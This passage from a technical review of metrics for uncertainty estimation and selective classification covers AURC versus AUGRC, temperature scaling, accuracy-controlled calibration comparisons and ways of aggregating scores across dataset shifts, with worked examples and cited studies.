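where R(c) is the error rate among the most confident share c of the cases. Lower is better. The area under the accuracy-rejection curve is 1 − AURC, so reporting both adds nothing.

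A classifier's AURC depends on its accuracy as well as its ordering. With an overall error rate of e, the best possible ordering puts every correct prediction before every wrong one and has an AURC of

AURC* = e + (1 − e) log(1 − e).

Excess AURC is AURC minus AURC*. It is meant to remove the effect of accuracy and measure only how well the confidences order the cases, but *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) cites several demonstrations that it fails to do so. For example, two classifiers whose confidences are unrelated to correctness both order their cases at random, so their orderings are equally useless. Yet if their error rates are 30% and 5%, their excess AURCs are 0.250 and 0.049.

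Traub and colleagues propose a different area. Generalised risk at coverage c is the share of all cases, rejected ones included, that the classifier both accepts and gets wrong. It equals c · R(c), and its average over all coverages is the AUGRC:

AUGRC = ∫ from 0 to 1 of c · R(c) dc.

AUGRC ranges from 0 to 0.5, and it is half the probability that, of two randomly chosen cases, the more confident one is wrong. (Traub and colleagues describe it as that probability without the half, although their formula includes it.)

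For model B, R(c) is 0.04 up to a coverage of 0.5 and 0.56 − 0.26/c above that. Integrating gives an AURC of 0.02 + 0.28 − 0.26 log 2 = 0.120 and an AUGRC of 0.005 + 0.080 = 0.085. For model A, R(c) is 0.30 at every coverage.

| Model | AURC | Excess AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.300 | 0.250 | 0.150 |
| B and C | 0.120 | 0.069 | 0.085 |

The areas under two curves don't show whether the curves cross. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) warns that a method can lead at coverages of 50–70%, trail at 80%, and still have the better area, and it describes such a case with Monte Carlo dropout. A clinic that knows it will keep 80% of cases should compare the curves at 80%.

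### How much each error counts

Suppose a wrong prediction has rank fraction r, meaning that a share r of the n cases has at least its confidence. It enters the accepted set at coverage r and stays there. At every coverage c above r it adds 1/(nc) to the selective risk and 1/n to the generalised risk. Integrating from r to 1 gives its contribution to each area:

AURC: −log(r)/n

AUGRC: (1 − r)/n

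| Rank fraction of the error | Weight in AURC | Weight in AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.999 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

AURC weights an error by approximately minus the logarithm of its confidence rank, taken as a fraction of all cases, just as NLL uses minus the logarithm of the probability of the true class. Among 10,000 cases, an error in the most confident prediction counts about 14 times as much as one in the middle of the ranking under AURC, and twice as much under AUGRC.

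A classifier can therefore have a better AURC than another despite being worse in both accuracy and ordering. Suppose two classifiers each make 20 predictions, ranked from most to least confident. The first makes two errors, ranked 1st and 20th, and the second makes three, ranked 8th, 10th and 12th. The first is more accurate, at 90% against 85%. Its ordering is also better, because a randomly chosen correct prediction outranks a randomly chosen error 50% of the time, compared with 47% for the second. Yet the first has the worse AURC, at 0.182 against 0.118. Its AUGRC is better, at 0.053 against 0.083.

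Traub and colleagues found the same reversal on the CIFAR-10 test images. They compared the entropy of Monte Carlo dropout's predictions with a score from DeepGamblers, a method that trains a network to output its own signal for abstaining. DeepGamblers was more accurate and ordered its predictions better, but dropout had the better AURC. A few of DeepGamblers' 446 errors caused the reversal because they were made with high confidence. The images behind those few errors were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so AURC may amplify label noise.

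Whether the heavier weight is a defect depends on the coverage at which someone will use the classifier. In the example with 20 predictions, a user who accepts only the top two gets one error from the first classifier and none from the second, so the AURC ranking is correct for that user. A user who accepts 18 gets one error from the first and three from the second. AURC weights coverages of 1% and 90% equally, even though the curve at very low coverage is estimated from only a few cases. AUGRC is therefore the safer summary for a general comparison, but a user who plans to accept very few cases should examine that end of the curve directly.

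### How often the choice of area changes a ranking

Traub and colleagues set five requirements for a metric that averages over all thresholds:

- It should depend on both accuracy and the ordering.
- Improving one of these while holding the other fixed should improve the metric.
- The ordering part should have an intuitive meaning, based on how far the order is from the best one.
- The metric should work with any confidence score, including scores that aren't probabilities.
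- It should work with measures of error other than right or wrong.

By their assessment, AURC fails the second and third requirements and AUGRC meets all five. NLL and the Brier score fail the second because they also depend on calibration. This dependence is a fault only if the sole purpose is to decide which cases to reject, and it is a reason to use those scores if the user needs the probabilities themselves.

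They then ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets: house numbers, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, wildlife photographs, a regrouped version of ImageNet and tissue slides. The scores included softmax confidence, entropy, several versions of Monte Carlo dropout and specially trained networks. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six unshifted test sets. The rankings came from 500 random resamples of each test set, and significance tests suggested they were stable.

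Part of this change came from training, because Traub and colleagues used each metric to select some of the training settings as well as to rank the results. Their appendix also ranks the scores with the same settings for both metrics, on the original test sets. There, the two metrics give a different set of top three scores on only two of the six datasets, CIFAR-10 and the house numbers, so the choice of area still matters, but less than it appears to from the headline figure.

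With those fixed settings, the two metrics ranked all 13 scores identically on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and only one score moved, by one place, on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. Corruption causes many more errors, so a few highly ranked errors probably matter less. The metrics agreed less on the shifted versions of the wildlife photographs and the regrouped ImageNet, where some scores moved by three or four places, partly because several were nearly tied.

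None of the 13 scores came from a deep ensemble, so the study doesn't show whether the choice of area would change an ensemble's rank. In *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024), an ensemble that rejected cases by softmax confidence always ranked first on relative error rate, but at every target coverage at least nine other methods were statistically indistinguishable from it.

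### Estimating the areas from a finite test set

With n cases and no ties, the standard estimate of AURC is the average of the n selective risks:

AURC ≈ (1/n) Σ_k (errors among the k most confident cases) / k.

*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) also gives an equivalent form, a weighted sum over the errors, in which an error at rank t from the top has weight 1/t + 1/(t+1) + … + 1/n. This weight is approximately −log(t/n), the weight derived above for an unlimited population.

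Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, analysed how well the estimate matches the population value. On average, the estimate's weights are slightly too high for the least confident cases and too low for the most confident ones. These weights are also least certain for the most confident cases, where they are largest. The estimate still converges to the population AURC, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as √(log n / n).

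A short derivation gives the net bias. If no confidences tie, the k most confident cases in a sample are a random draw from everything in the population above the confidence of case k + 1. Their expected error rate is therefore the population's selective risk at that threshold. Averaging over k gives

expected estimate = AURC + (e − e₁)/n,

where e is the overall error rate and e₁ is the average selective risk when the threshold is set at the highest confidence in the sample. For any useful confidence score, e₁ is below e, so the bias is upward but never more than e/n. With 500 cases and an error rate of 30%, it is at most 0.0006.

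This is much smaller than ECE's noise floor of 0.063 for the same number of cases and the same accuracy. Random variation is a bigger problem for AURC. If a classifier with a 30% error rate orders its cases at random, its estimated AURC on 500 cases has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.21/500) = 0.029. A difference of 0.01 between two methods therefore means little without a paired comparison on the same cases.

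Other estimators are less reliable than the standard one. Franc, Prusa and Voracek proposed a simpler score, SELE, as a lower bound on the standard estimate. Zhou and colleagues split test sets into batches of 8 to 1,024 cases and compared each batch's estimate with the value from the whole set. On a collection of product reviews, SELE was too low and twice SELE was too high, while the standard estimate approached the whole-set value as the batches grew. A second estimator they derived, with weights of −log(t/(n + 1)), also converged, but it always gives a lower value than the standard one. Zhou and colleagues left the question of how the estimators behave under dataset shift to future work.

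Pooling predictions from several training runs can cause larger errors. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) fitted a separate temperature in each of five folds (parts of the data held out in turn). The paper warns that the AURC of the pooled predictions can differ noticeably from the average of the five separate AURCs, because a confidence of 0.9 may mean different things in different folds. Averaging the separate AURCs avoids the problem. Another option is to convert confidences to percentile ranks within each fold before pooling. Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) did this for a sensitivity analysis in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*.

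### Misclassification AUROC

Some papers measure the ordering alone with the misclassification AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen error, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for model A and 0.81 for B and C. Traub and colleagues derive its exact relation to AUGRC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · acc · (1 − acc) + (1 − acc)²/2.

The second term is the lowest AUGRC possible at that accuracy, and the first is how much imperfect ordering adds to it. For model B, the second term is 0.045 and the first is 0.040.

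Ashukha and colleagues argue that papers should not compare this AUROC between models, because each model makes different mistakes and so each AUROC is for a different task of telling right predictions from wrong ones. A model's AUROC can even fall because the model has corrected the mistakes that were easiest to detect. Suppose a new version of model B keeps all its confidences but corrects 20 of its errors on the hard cases. Its accuracy rises from 70% to 90%, but its AUROC falls from 0.81 to 0.67, because two of its ten errors are now confident, compared with two of 30 before. AURC improves from 0.120 to 0.058, and AUGRC from 0.085 to 0.035.

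The objection applies to any comparison between a deep ensemble and a single network, since they get different cases wrong, and to comparisons of one network before and after a shift. It doesn't apply when confidence scores are compared on the same predictions. Gogulapati compared scores for a single network on clean CIFAR-10 images. The AUROCs were 0.923 for softmax confidence and 0.822 for a distance between internal features, and both involve the same 708 errors. Sadib and colleagues made a similar comparison within one type of deep ensemble. On both AURC and AUGRC, softmax confidence and the variance of the members' predictions ranked errors better than mutual information, which measures how much the members disagree.

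Areas under rejection curves depend on accuracy as well as on how well uncertainty orders the predictions, and the influence of accuracy grows under shift. Suppose a classifier's AUROC stays at 0.90 while its accuracy falls from 95% to 60%. Its AUGRC rises from 0.006 to 0.104, and the part due to imperfect ordering shrinks from 79% of the total to 23%. On badly corrupted images, a method with a smaller AUGRC may simply be more accurate.

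### Thresholds fixed before the shift

A point on the curve gives the accuracy at a chosen rejection rate, but a deployed system usually uses a fixed confidence threshold. Suppose that on clean data model B gives a confidence of 0.99 to 90% of cases and 0.70 to the rest. A clinic sets its threshold at 0.9 and expects to send 10% of cases to a doctor. On the 100 shifted cases, the same threshold rejects 50%, and the accepted half is 96% accurate, rather than the 73% that the shifted-data curve shows at a rejection rate of 10%.

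If B's confidences on the shifted cases were 0.99 and 0.95, the curve would be the same, but the clinic would reject nothing and accept all 30 errors. Accuracy-rejection curves can't distinguish the two situations because they reset the threshold for every test set.

Sadib and colleagues measured the effect with an ensemble of five networks that classified thyroid nodules on ultrasound images. They set the thresholds for referring images to a radiologist on one dataset, then applied them unchanged to another with a different source, class balance and cropping method. The disagreement threshold was meant to leave half of the images unreferred, but the system also referred images with intermediate probabilities, so the expected referral rate was somewhat above 50%. On the new data, the rate was 83.7%. (The 31% referral rate they report for the original data comes from a looser threshold and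 isn't comparable.) The ensemble's ECE rose from 0.014 to 0.190.

Statistical guarantees for a threshold can fail under dataset shift because they assume that future data come from the same distribution as the data used to choose the threshold. Gogulapati chose thresholds on 1,000 labelled images so that, with 95% confidence, the error rate among accepted images would be at most 5%. With the entropy of the predictions as the score, the system accepted 85% of the test images and was wrong on 2% of those. The experiment used one trained network and only clean images.

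Evidence on rejection under shift is still limited. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* found that the methods it tested failed to reject consistently under shift. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) notes that few papers study rejection under shift, and that those focus on new classes and neglect covariate shift.

A clinic can keep its rejection rate fixed without labels by always sending the least confident 10% of each day's cases to a doctor. The curve for the shifted data then describes the clinic's accuracy, if each day's cases resemble the test set. But with a fixed rate, the clinic can't use a change in the rejection rate as a warning of shift. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) computes a bound on the share of cases that a threshold should accept if the data haven't changed, and treats a violation as a sign of shift. For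 a system with a fixed threshold, a study can report the rejection rate and accuracy at that threshold on both clean and shifted data, using the same saved predictions as the curve.

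## Controlling for temperature and accuracy

A method can beat another on NLL, the Brier score or ECE because its confidences are better scaled or because it classifies more cases correctly. An engineer can often fix the scale afterwards with a single temperature, and can measure accuracy without an uncertainty metric. Some researchers therefore hold temperature or accuracy fixed when they compare methods, to see what else each method contributes.

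### What one temperature can repair

The reliability term of a proper score includes both errors that a single temperature would remove and errors that would remain. To separate them in the worked example, suppose an engineer divides each model's logits by the temperature that minimises that model's NLL on the same 100 shifted cases. The results below are a derivation.

| Model | Best temperature | Confidences after scaling | NLL before | NLL after | ECE before | ECE after |
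|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1.8 | 0.93 and 0.62 | 0.513 | 0.463 | 0.145 | 0.104 |
| C | 4.6 | 0.95 and 0.55 | 0.692 | 0.438 | 0.150 | 0.056 |

After scaling, NLL ranks the models C, B, A, so the worst model becomes the best. The observed frequencies are 96% on the easy half and 44% on the hard half, or log-odds of about 3.2 and −0.2. Model C's log-odds are 13.8 and 0.85, and dividing them by 4.6 gives 3.0 and 0.19, close to the observed values. Model B's log-odds are 4.6 and 0.85, so any temperature that keeps it suitably confident on the easy half leaves it much too confident on the hard half.

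Under NLL, the reliability term was 0.086 for B and 0.265 for C. The best single temperature removed 0.050 of B's term and left 0.036. For C, it removed 0.253 and left 0.012, so most of C's miscalibration came from the scale of its logits.

Scaling also changes ECE, which now ranks C ahead of B. Model A still ranks first with an ECE of zero, so ECE remains insensitive to resolution even after scaling.

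### The calibrated log-likelihood

Ashukha and colleagues made this adjustment a rule for comparing methods. Their calibrated log-likelihood is the average log-probability of the true class at each method's best temperature. They argue that comparing methods at any other temperature can produce an arbitrary ranking. The metric scores each network after recalibration, so a method does not rank higher just because its logits happened to be well scaled at the end of training.

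Ashukha and colleagues fit the temperature on labelled test data, because holding out part of the training set would leave the networks with less to learn from and make them no longer comparable with networks trained on the full set. They split the test set at random into two halves, fit the temperature on each half and compute the score on the other. They average the results over five random splits, because a single split gives an unbiased but noisy estimate.

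Estimating the temperature raises the expected NLL only slightly when the test set is large. By the usual large-sample approximation, fitting one parameter on m cases raises it by about 1/(2m). The increase is about 0.0001 when fitting on half of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, but about 0.01 when fitting on half of a test set of 100.

Temperature scaling removed much of the apparent advantage that several methods had over a single network. Ashukha and colleagues compared an ordinary 164-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with variational inference and with a Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution to the weights around a trained network. After scaling, both methods had an NLL of 0.146 with ten random draws each, while the single network had 0.144. A deep ensemble of ten networks had 0.107. Lower confidence alone can't explain the ensemble's advantage, because the single network was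 also scaled with its best temperature.

A gap of 0.037 in NLL is hard to interpret, so Ashukha and colleagues also express each result as a number of networks. This number, the deep ensemble equivalent, is the size of the smallest deep ensemble with the same calibrated log-likelihood as the method, interpolated between whole numbers. On ImageNet, 50 draws from variational inference were equivalent to 1.2 networks, and on CIFAR-10, 100 draws of Monte Carlo dropout in a wide ResNet were equivalent to 1.4.

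### A reversal on ImageNet

The clearest reversal involved test-time augmentation, in which each member of an ensemble classifies its own randomly cropped and flipped copy of the image. The number of network evaluations stays the same. For deep ensembles of 50-layer ResNets on ImageNet, augmentation improved accuracy but worsened the log-likelihood at the default temperature of 1. After scaling, the augmented ensembles had the better log-likelihood, provided they were large enough:

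| Members | NLL after scaling, without augmentation | NLL after scaling, with augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.823 | 0.855 |
| 10 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| 50 | 0.788 | 0.739 |

The five-member ensemble evidently had some problem besides temperature. Perhaps five random crops are too few to make up for the parts of the image each crop cuts off.

Ashukha and colleagues attribute the temperature problem to the severity of the standard ImageNet crops, and found that milder crops avoided it. They also note that severe crops can give much better final results after fitting a temperature. An engineer who compared only unscaled likelihoods would have rejected augmentation for the 50-member ensemble and missed an improvement of 0.049.

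The unscaled likelihood is still the relevant score for a system that will run at the default temperature, and in such a system the augmented ensemble is worse. Using the calibrated log-likelihood assumes that someone will scale the temperature.

### Scaling an ensemble after averaging

Rahaman and Thiery argue in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* that an ensemble needs its temperature fitted to the averaged prediction. Averaging lowers confidence, which improves calibration only if the members are overconfident. Networks trained with mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, are typically underconfident. Rahaman and Thiery trained networks with mixup and Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-100 and found an average ECE of 4.92% for the individual models and 9.05% for their ensemble.

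The same thing can happen when each member is calibrated separately, because averaging calibrated members tends to produce an underconfident ensemble. Rahaman and Thiery recommend averaging the probabilities first, then taking their logarithms, dividing by one temperature and applying softmax. With small training sets, such as 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, this could halve the ECE of an ordinary deep ensemble. Recalibration methods with more parameters offered no significant advantage and overfitted the very small validation sets, which is one argument for a control that adjusts only the temperature.

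### Which data should set the temperature under shift

Because Ashukha and colleagues used unshifted test data, the best temperature for one half of the data was also about right for the other half. Under dataset shift, the best temperature for the original (source) data can differ from the best one for the shifted (target) data. Rahaman and Thiery saw a similar effect within a single test set. Their CIFAR-10 ensembles became more overconfident on images further from the training set, even though they spread their probabilities more widely on those images.

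A source-fitted temperature shows how a system would perform if its owners deployed it without labels from the new setting. Ovadia and colleagues fitted theirs this way. A target-fitted temperature shows how much performance the owners could recover after labelling some shifted cases.

Whether the temperature is fitted on source or target data can change which method has the lower NLL. Suppose a temperature of 1 was best on the source data for both model B and model C. At that temperature, their NLLs on the shifted cases are 0.513 and 0.692, so a clinic with no local labels should prefer B. Refitting the temperatures on target data lowers the NLLs to 0.463 and 0.438, so a clinic that plans to label local cases should prefer C. The clinic would not need many labels, because fitting the temperature on 100 cases gives an expected NLL only about 0.005 above that of the best temperature, while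 refitting lowers C's NLL by about 0.25.

Target fitting can also assume too much, because fitting a separate temperature for each type and severity of corruption produces scores for a system that recognises every kind of shift and has labels for each. Mehrtens, González and Mukhopadhyay (2022) did this in part in *Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization*. They used five-fold cross-validation on labelled test data to fit temperatures separately for each dataset and each level of corruption. They chose this method because a temperature that suits the original data may not suit the shifted data, and because they wanted more consistent ECE rankings.

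Their results still show large calibration errors. A deep ensemble of five small ResNets had an ECE of 0.023 on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0.170 at the highest corruption level. A single temperature was used for all 19 corruption types at that level, so it may have suited few of them. But the published values may also come from unscaled predictions or a failed fit. In the same table, a BatchEnsemble was 90.5% accurate on clean images and had an ECE of 0.097, roughly what a classifier would get if its confidence were near 100% on every image. A temperature that minimises NLL should not leave a network that overconfident. The published values are therefore weak evidence about how much calibration error remains after proper target fitting.

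A study can report NLL at both temperatures instead of choosing one. The difference between the two values is how much the loss would fall if the temperature were fitted with labels from the new setting.

### ECE before and after scaling

Rankings of image classifiers by ECE before and after temperature scaling have little correlation. This holds for large collections of both convolutional networks and vision transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet. In one smaller comparison of networks trained with different losses, the correlation on CIFAR-100 was negative. The number of bins used to compute ECE also matters more after scaling than before.

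Part of the explanation is probably that ECE before scaling mostly reflects general overconfidence, which the temperature removes. The remaining ECE comes from miscalibration that one temperature can't fix and from sampling noise, which is then a larger share of the total. Although these results come from unshifted data, they undermine the common inference that a network with a low ECE straight out of training is a good starting point for a system that will be recalibrated.

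### How much of a score is accuracy

Removing the temperature error makes the log-likelihood more dependent on accuracy. Ashukha and colleagues found that the correlation between log-likelihood and accuracy across ensembling methods was above 0.86 before temperature scaling and above 0.95 after it. A correlation of 0.95 means accuracy accounts for about 90% of the variance in the calibrated log-likelihood. When a paper presents a better calibrated log-likelihood as evidence of better uncertainty estimates, the improvement may therefore mostly reflect higher accuracy.

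Two methods with about the same accuracy can still differ enough in NLL after temperature scaling to matter. On CIFAR-10 with a VGG16 network, Ashukha and colleagues measured an error rate of 5.82% and a scaled NLL of 0.201 for the Laplace approximation, compared with 5.83% and 0.223 for a single network. The correlation between accuracy and scaled NLL is high partly because the methods in the comparison differ so much in accuracy.

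ECE depends on accuracy too, since it equals mean confidence minus accuracy for a classifier that is overconfident in every bin. Mehrtens and colleagues tested a training penalty that makes ensemble members disagree on images of random noise. At the highest corruption level, the penalty raised a deep ensemble's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 54.3% to 57.9% and lowered its ECE from 0.170 to 0.134. Both changes are 3.6 percentage points. If the ensemble was overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence was 0.713 with and without the penalty, and the whole improvement in ECE came from higher accuracy.

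A different penalty, which spreads the members' probabilities across the wrong classes, lowered ECE further, to 0.126, but raised accuracy by only 0.6 points. By the same arithmetic, most of the improvement in ECE came from lower confidence, which temperature scaling could also have achieved. Judged by ECE alone, the two penalties would seem to do much the same thing.

### Matching accuracy in comparisons of language models

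Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* that accuracy makes ordinary comparisons of ECE and Brier scores unfair. They studied language models that answer questions, and obtained the model's confidence in each answer in three ways: asking it for a number from 0 to 100, measuring the probability it gives to "true" when asked whether its answer is correct, and counting how many of ten sampled answers agree with the first.

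Their starting point is a pair of models that are both 100% confident in every answer. The two treat confidence identically, yet the more accurate one has the better ECE and Brier score. To generalise this, they suppose that two models have the same distribution of confidences on their right answers, with mean μ₁, and the same distribution on their wrong answers, with mean μ₀. If both models are overconfident in every bin, a model with accuracy a has

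ECE = aμ₁ + (1 − a)μ₀ − a.

With μ₁ = 0.95 and μ₀ = 0.85, ECE is 0.22 at an accuracy of 70% and 0.04 at 90%. Yang and colleagues offer this as an illustration and don't claim that real models differ only in accuracy. They also found the pattern in data, where differences in accuracy and ECE had a correlation of −0.67 across 40 combinations of a model pair and a dataset.

They propose three ways to control for accuracy, under the name ACE, which has nothing to do with adaptive calibration error:

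- Instance alignment keeps only the questions that both models answered correctly or both answered wrongly. The median share of questions kept was 78%.
- Distribution alignment keeps every question but reweights the more accurate model's answers until its weighted accuracy equals the other model's. To go from accuracy a to a lower accuracy t, each right answer gets a weight of t/a and each wrong answer a weight of (1 − t)/(1 − a).
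- Candidate alignment collects the answers of both models and has each model rate all of them, so both state confidences about the same set of answers.

Yang and colleagues applied these to open models of different sizes, and to models that reasoned more or less before answering. Eight model pairs, five datasets and three kinds of confidence gave 120 comparisons. The model with the better raw ECE stayed ahead under all three alignments in only 34 comparisons (28.3%).

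One of the comparisons used stated confidences on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. It pitted a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, which was right 41.4% of the time, against one with 72 billion, which was right 71.7% of the time:

| Comparison | ECE of the 7B model | ECE of the 72B model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 32.8% | 20.6% |
| Instance-aligned | 27.0% | 27.6% |
| Distribution-aligned | 32.8% | 40.0% |
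| Candidate-aligned | 28.4% | 18.6% |

Strong evidence for a reversal is less common than the headline figure suggests, because each comparison had three chances to reverse and many of the differences were small. Yang and colleagues applied a stricter test based on resampling the questions, which counts a reversal only if the raw and aligned differences have opposite signs and both 95% intervals exclude zero. By that standard, 31 of the 120 comparisons had a reversal in ECE and 45 had one in the Brier score. Of the original reversals, 25 occurred only under candidate alignment, which replaces answering questions with judging answers.

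### What reweighting does to a calibrated model

If alignment reverses a ranking, the raw ranking was misleading only if the aligned one is a better guide to calibration. The following example suggests that under distribution alignment it may not be. Suppose one classifier assigns 0.90 confidence to every case and is right 90% of the time, while a rival assigns 0.85 and is right 70% of the time. Bringing the first classifier down to 70% accuracy requires weighting each right answer by 0.78 and each wrong answer by 3.

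| Classifier | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Raw ECE | ECE after reweighting to 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 90% | 0.90 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Overconfident | 70% | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The calibrated classifier loses to an overconfident one. The ranking by Brier score for the event "the predicted class is right" also reverses, because the calibrated classifier's score worsens from 0.09 to 0.25 while the overconfident one's stays at 0.23.

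The problem remains when confidence varies from case to case, because reweighting multiplies the odds of being right by the same factor at every level of confidence. In this example the factor is 0.26, so a calibrated classifier would appear to be right on only 28% of the cases to which it assigns a confidence of 0.60. Nobody using the classifier would encounter the reweighted population, in which each error occurs three times as often as it really does and correct answers are rarer.

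Yang and colleagues state that the method assumes the confidences on right answers, and those on wrong answers, stay comparable as accuracy changes. A model whose confidence falls appropriately on harder questions violates this assumption. If the distributions of confidence on right and wrong answers both stay fixed, a model that is calibrated at one accuracy must be miscalibrated at every other, unless its confidences separate right from wrong perfectly. Yang and colleagues justify the weights by analogy with causal inference, where researchers reweight groups to balance a background characteristic such as age. Unlike age, correctness results from the model's own prediction, and it is also one of the two things that calibration compares.

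Instance alignment also selects cases by their outcome, and it can distort the comparison in the opposite direction. Suppose one classifier states 0.90 and is right on 90 of 100 cases, while another states 0.70 and is right on 70, and its errors include all of the first one's. Both are perfectly calibrated. They have the same outcome on 80 cases and are right on 70 of those, or 87.5%. On that subset, the more accurate classifier has an ECE of 0.025 and the less accurate one 0.175. Under distribution alignment, the more accurate classifier has an ECE of 0.20 and the less accurate one 0. For the real models, the two alignments agreed on whether there was a reversal in 79.2% of comparisons, but this is limited support for either method because both select on outcomes.

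Candidate alignment avoids this objection because both models assess the same answers and neither model's successes determine the weights. But a model may assess other models' answers differently from its own, so the result may not apply to the confidence the model reports to a user.

Yang and colleagues consider raw ECE meaningful for one model on one set of predictions, and they advise reading the three alignments together. Their case is strongest on the narrower question of whether a more accurate model also recognises its own errors better. If a larger model has a better overall ECE than a smaller one but is more confident on the questions both get wrong, the overall ECE hides a weakness that matters to anyone relying on the larger model for hard questions. But they also recommend distribution alignment as the default for reporting, and the derivation above is a reason not to use it that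 way.

A simpler remedy for the example of two equally confident models is to fit a separate temperature to each. If both have confidence 0.99 on every case and are right 90% and 70% of the time, this brings their confidences to 0.90 and 0.70 and both ECEs to zero. The remaining difference in NLL then comes from accuracy. Splitting the Brier score separates accuracy from calibration without discarding or reweighting any cases. For the calibrated classifier and its overconfident rival in the table, the uncertainty terms are 0.09 and 0.21, which reflect accuracy alone. The reliability terms are 0 and 0.0225, and both resolution terms are zero. Most of the gap in Brier score is therefore due to accuracy, and the reliability terms still show correctly which classifier is calibrated.

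## Combining scores across kinds and degrees of shift

A benchmark with 16 types of corruption at five intensities produces 80 scores for each method. Researchers reduce these to one or a few numbers before comparing methods, and their choice of summary can change which method ranks first.

### Means, quartiles, worst cases and ranks

Suppose two methods have these NLLs on five shifted test sets of equal size, four mild and one severe:

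| Method | Each mild shift | Severe shift | Mean | Median | Worst case | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.50 | 4.00 | 1.20 | 0.50 | 4.00 | 1.2 |
| Q | 0.70 | 2.50 | 1.06 | 0.70 | 2.50 | 1.8 |

The mean and the worst case favour Q, while the median and the average rank favour P.

The unweighted mean is the expected loss of a user who meets each listed shift equally often. Few users do, and a user who knows roughly how common each shift is can weight the scores by those frequencies. Here P has the lower expected loss whenever the severe shift makes up less than about 12% of cases. The unweighted mean gives the severe shift a weight of 20%, and that shift contributes two thirds of P's total.

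Severe shifts dominate a mean NLL more easily than a mean Brier score because NLL has no upper limit. When Ovadia and colleagues tested a single network on corrupted ImageNet images, the third quartile of NLL was 2.3 times the first quartile; that ratio was 1.7 for the Brier score.

Quartiles limit the influence of extreme shifts and show part of the spread. The following ECE quartiles come from the same benchmark, over all the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10:

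| Method | First quartile | Median | Third quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |

The ensemble has the worst first quartile of the three and by far the best third quartile, so its advantage is on the corruptions that damage calibration most. (In the matching table for NLL, the CIFAR-10 rows seem to be printed in reverse order, since the 25th percentile is above the 75th.)

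Quartiles also don't show which shift produced which score. If one method scores 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 on three shifts (lower is better) and another scores 0.12, 0.22 and 0.05, the first is better on two of the three but has the higher median, 0.20 against 0.12. Taking the median of the per-shift differences avoids this problem because it compares the methods on the same shift.

The worst-case score matters to a user who must be safe under every listed shift. It depends on which shifts the benchmark's designers included, and it is too high on average because it is the largest of many noisy estimates. If a method had the same true score on 16 test sets, and each independent estimate had a standard error of 0.005, the largest estimate would be about 0.009 too high on average.

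To compute an average rank, researchers rank the methods on each test set, with the best ranked 1, then average each method's ranks. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) notes that some researchers prefer this to a mean or median because scores can be heavily skewed. But ranks don't reflect the size of the differences between scores. *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues, 2023) also shows that the order of two methods can depend on which others are in the comparison. In its example, with 108 time series datasets, replacing one weak classifier with another made two stronger ones swap places.

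Adding a method to a comparison can reverse the order of two others by average rank, even though their scores haven't changed. For example, if an ensemble beats dropout on three of five shifts, their average ranks are 1.4 and 1.6. Suppose a variant of dropout is then added that always does slightly worse than the original but still beats the ensemble on the other two shifts. The ensemble's average rank becomes 1.8 while dropout's stays at 1.6, so dropout now leads. Benchmarks of uncertainty often include such near-duplicates, such as dropout in all layers and dropout in the last layer only. In tests on recommender systems, *From Variability to Stability* (2024) also found that mean ranks were unstable when a near-copy of an existing method was added, while most other ways of combining scores were stable.

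Such a disagreement appears in *MVC-Bench* (Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026), which tested medical image classifiers built on models trained with paired images and text. It compared the paper's own training penalty with label smoothing, which trains a network on softened labels, across 12 combinations of network and image type. Under shift, the mean difference in ECE favoured label smoothing by 1.6 percentage points, but the median favoured the penalty by 0.6 points, and the penalty did better in eight of the 12 combinations. A test on the paired differences found no significant advantage for either method (p = 0.48).

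### Pooling the predictions

A researcher can also pool the predictions from all the test sets and compute one score, instead of combining separate scores. For NLL and the Brier score, the result equals the average of the separate scores weighted by the number of cases in each set, because both metrics are averages over cases. Pooled ECE can be lower than this weighted average, because gaps between confidence and accuracy in different test sets can cancel.

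Suppose test set s has n_s of the n cases, and the bins are the same for every set. Let D_sm be the number of correct predictions that set s has in bin m, minus the sum of their confidences. Then

ECE_s = (1/n_s) Σ_m |D_sm|

pooled ECE = (1/n) Σ_m |Σ_s D_sm| ≤ (1/n) Σ_m Σ_s |D_sm| = Σ_s (n_s/n) ECE_s.

Pooled ECE can therefore never exceed the weighted average of the separate ECEs. The two are equal only if, in every bin, no test set is overconfident while another is underconfident. (With equal-mass bins the inequality can fail, because the bin edges move when the sets are combined and may separate errors that cancelled before.)

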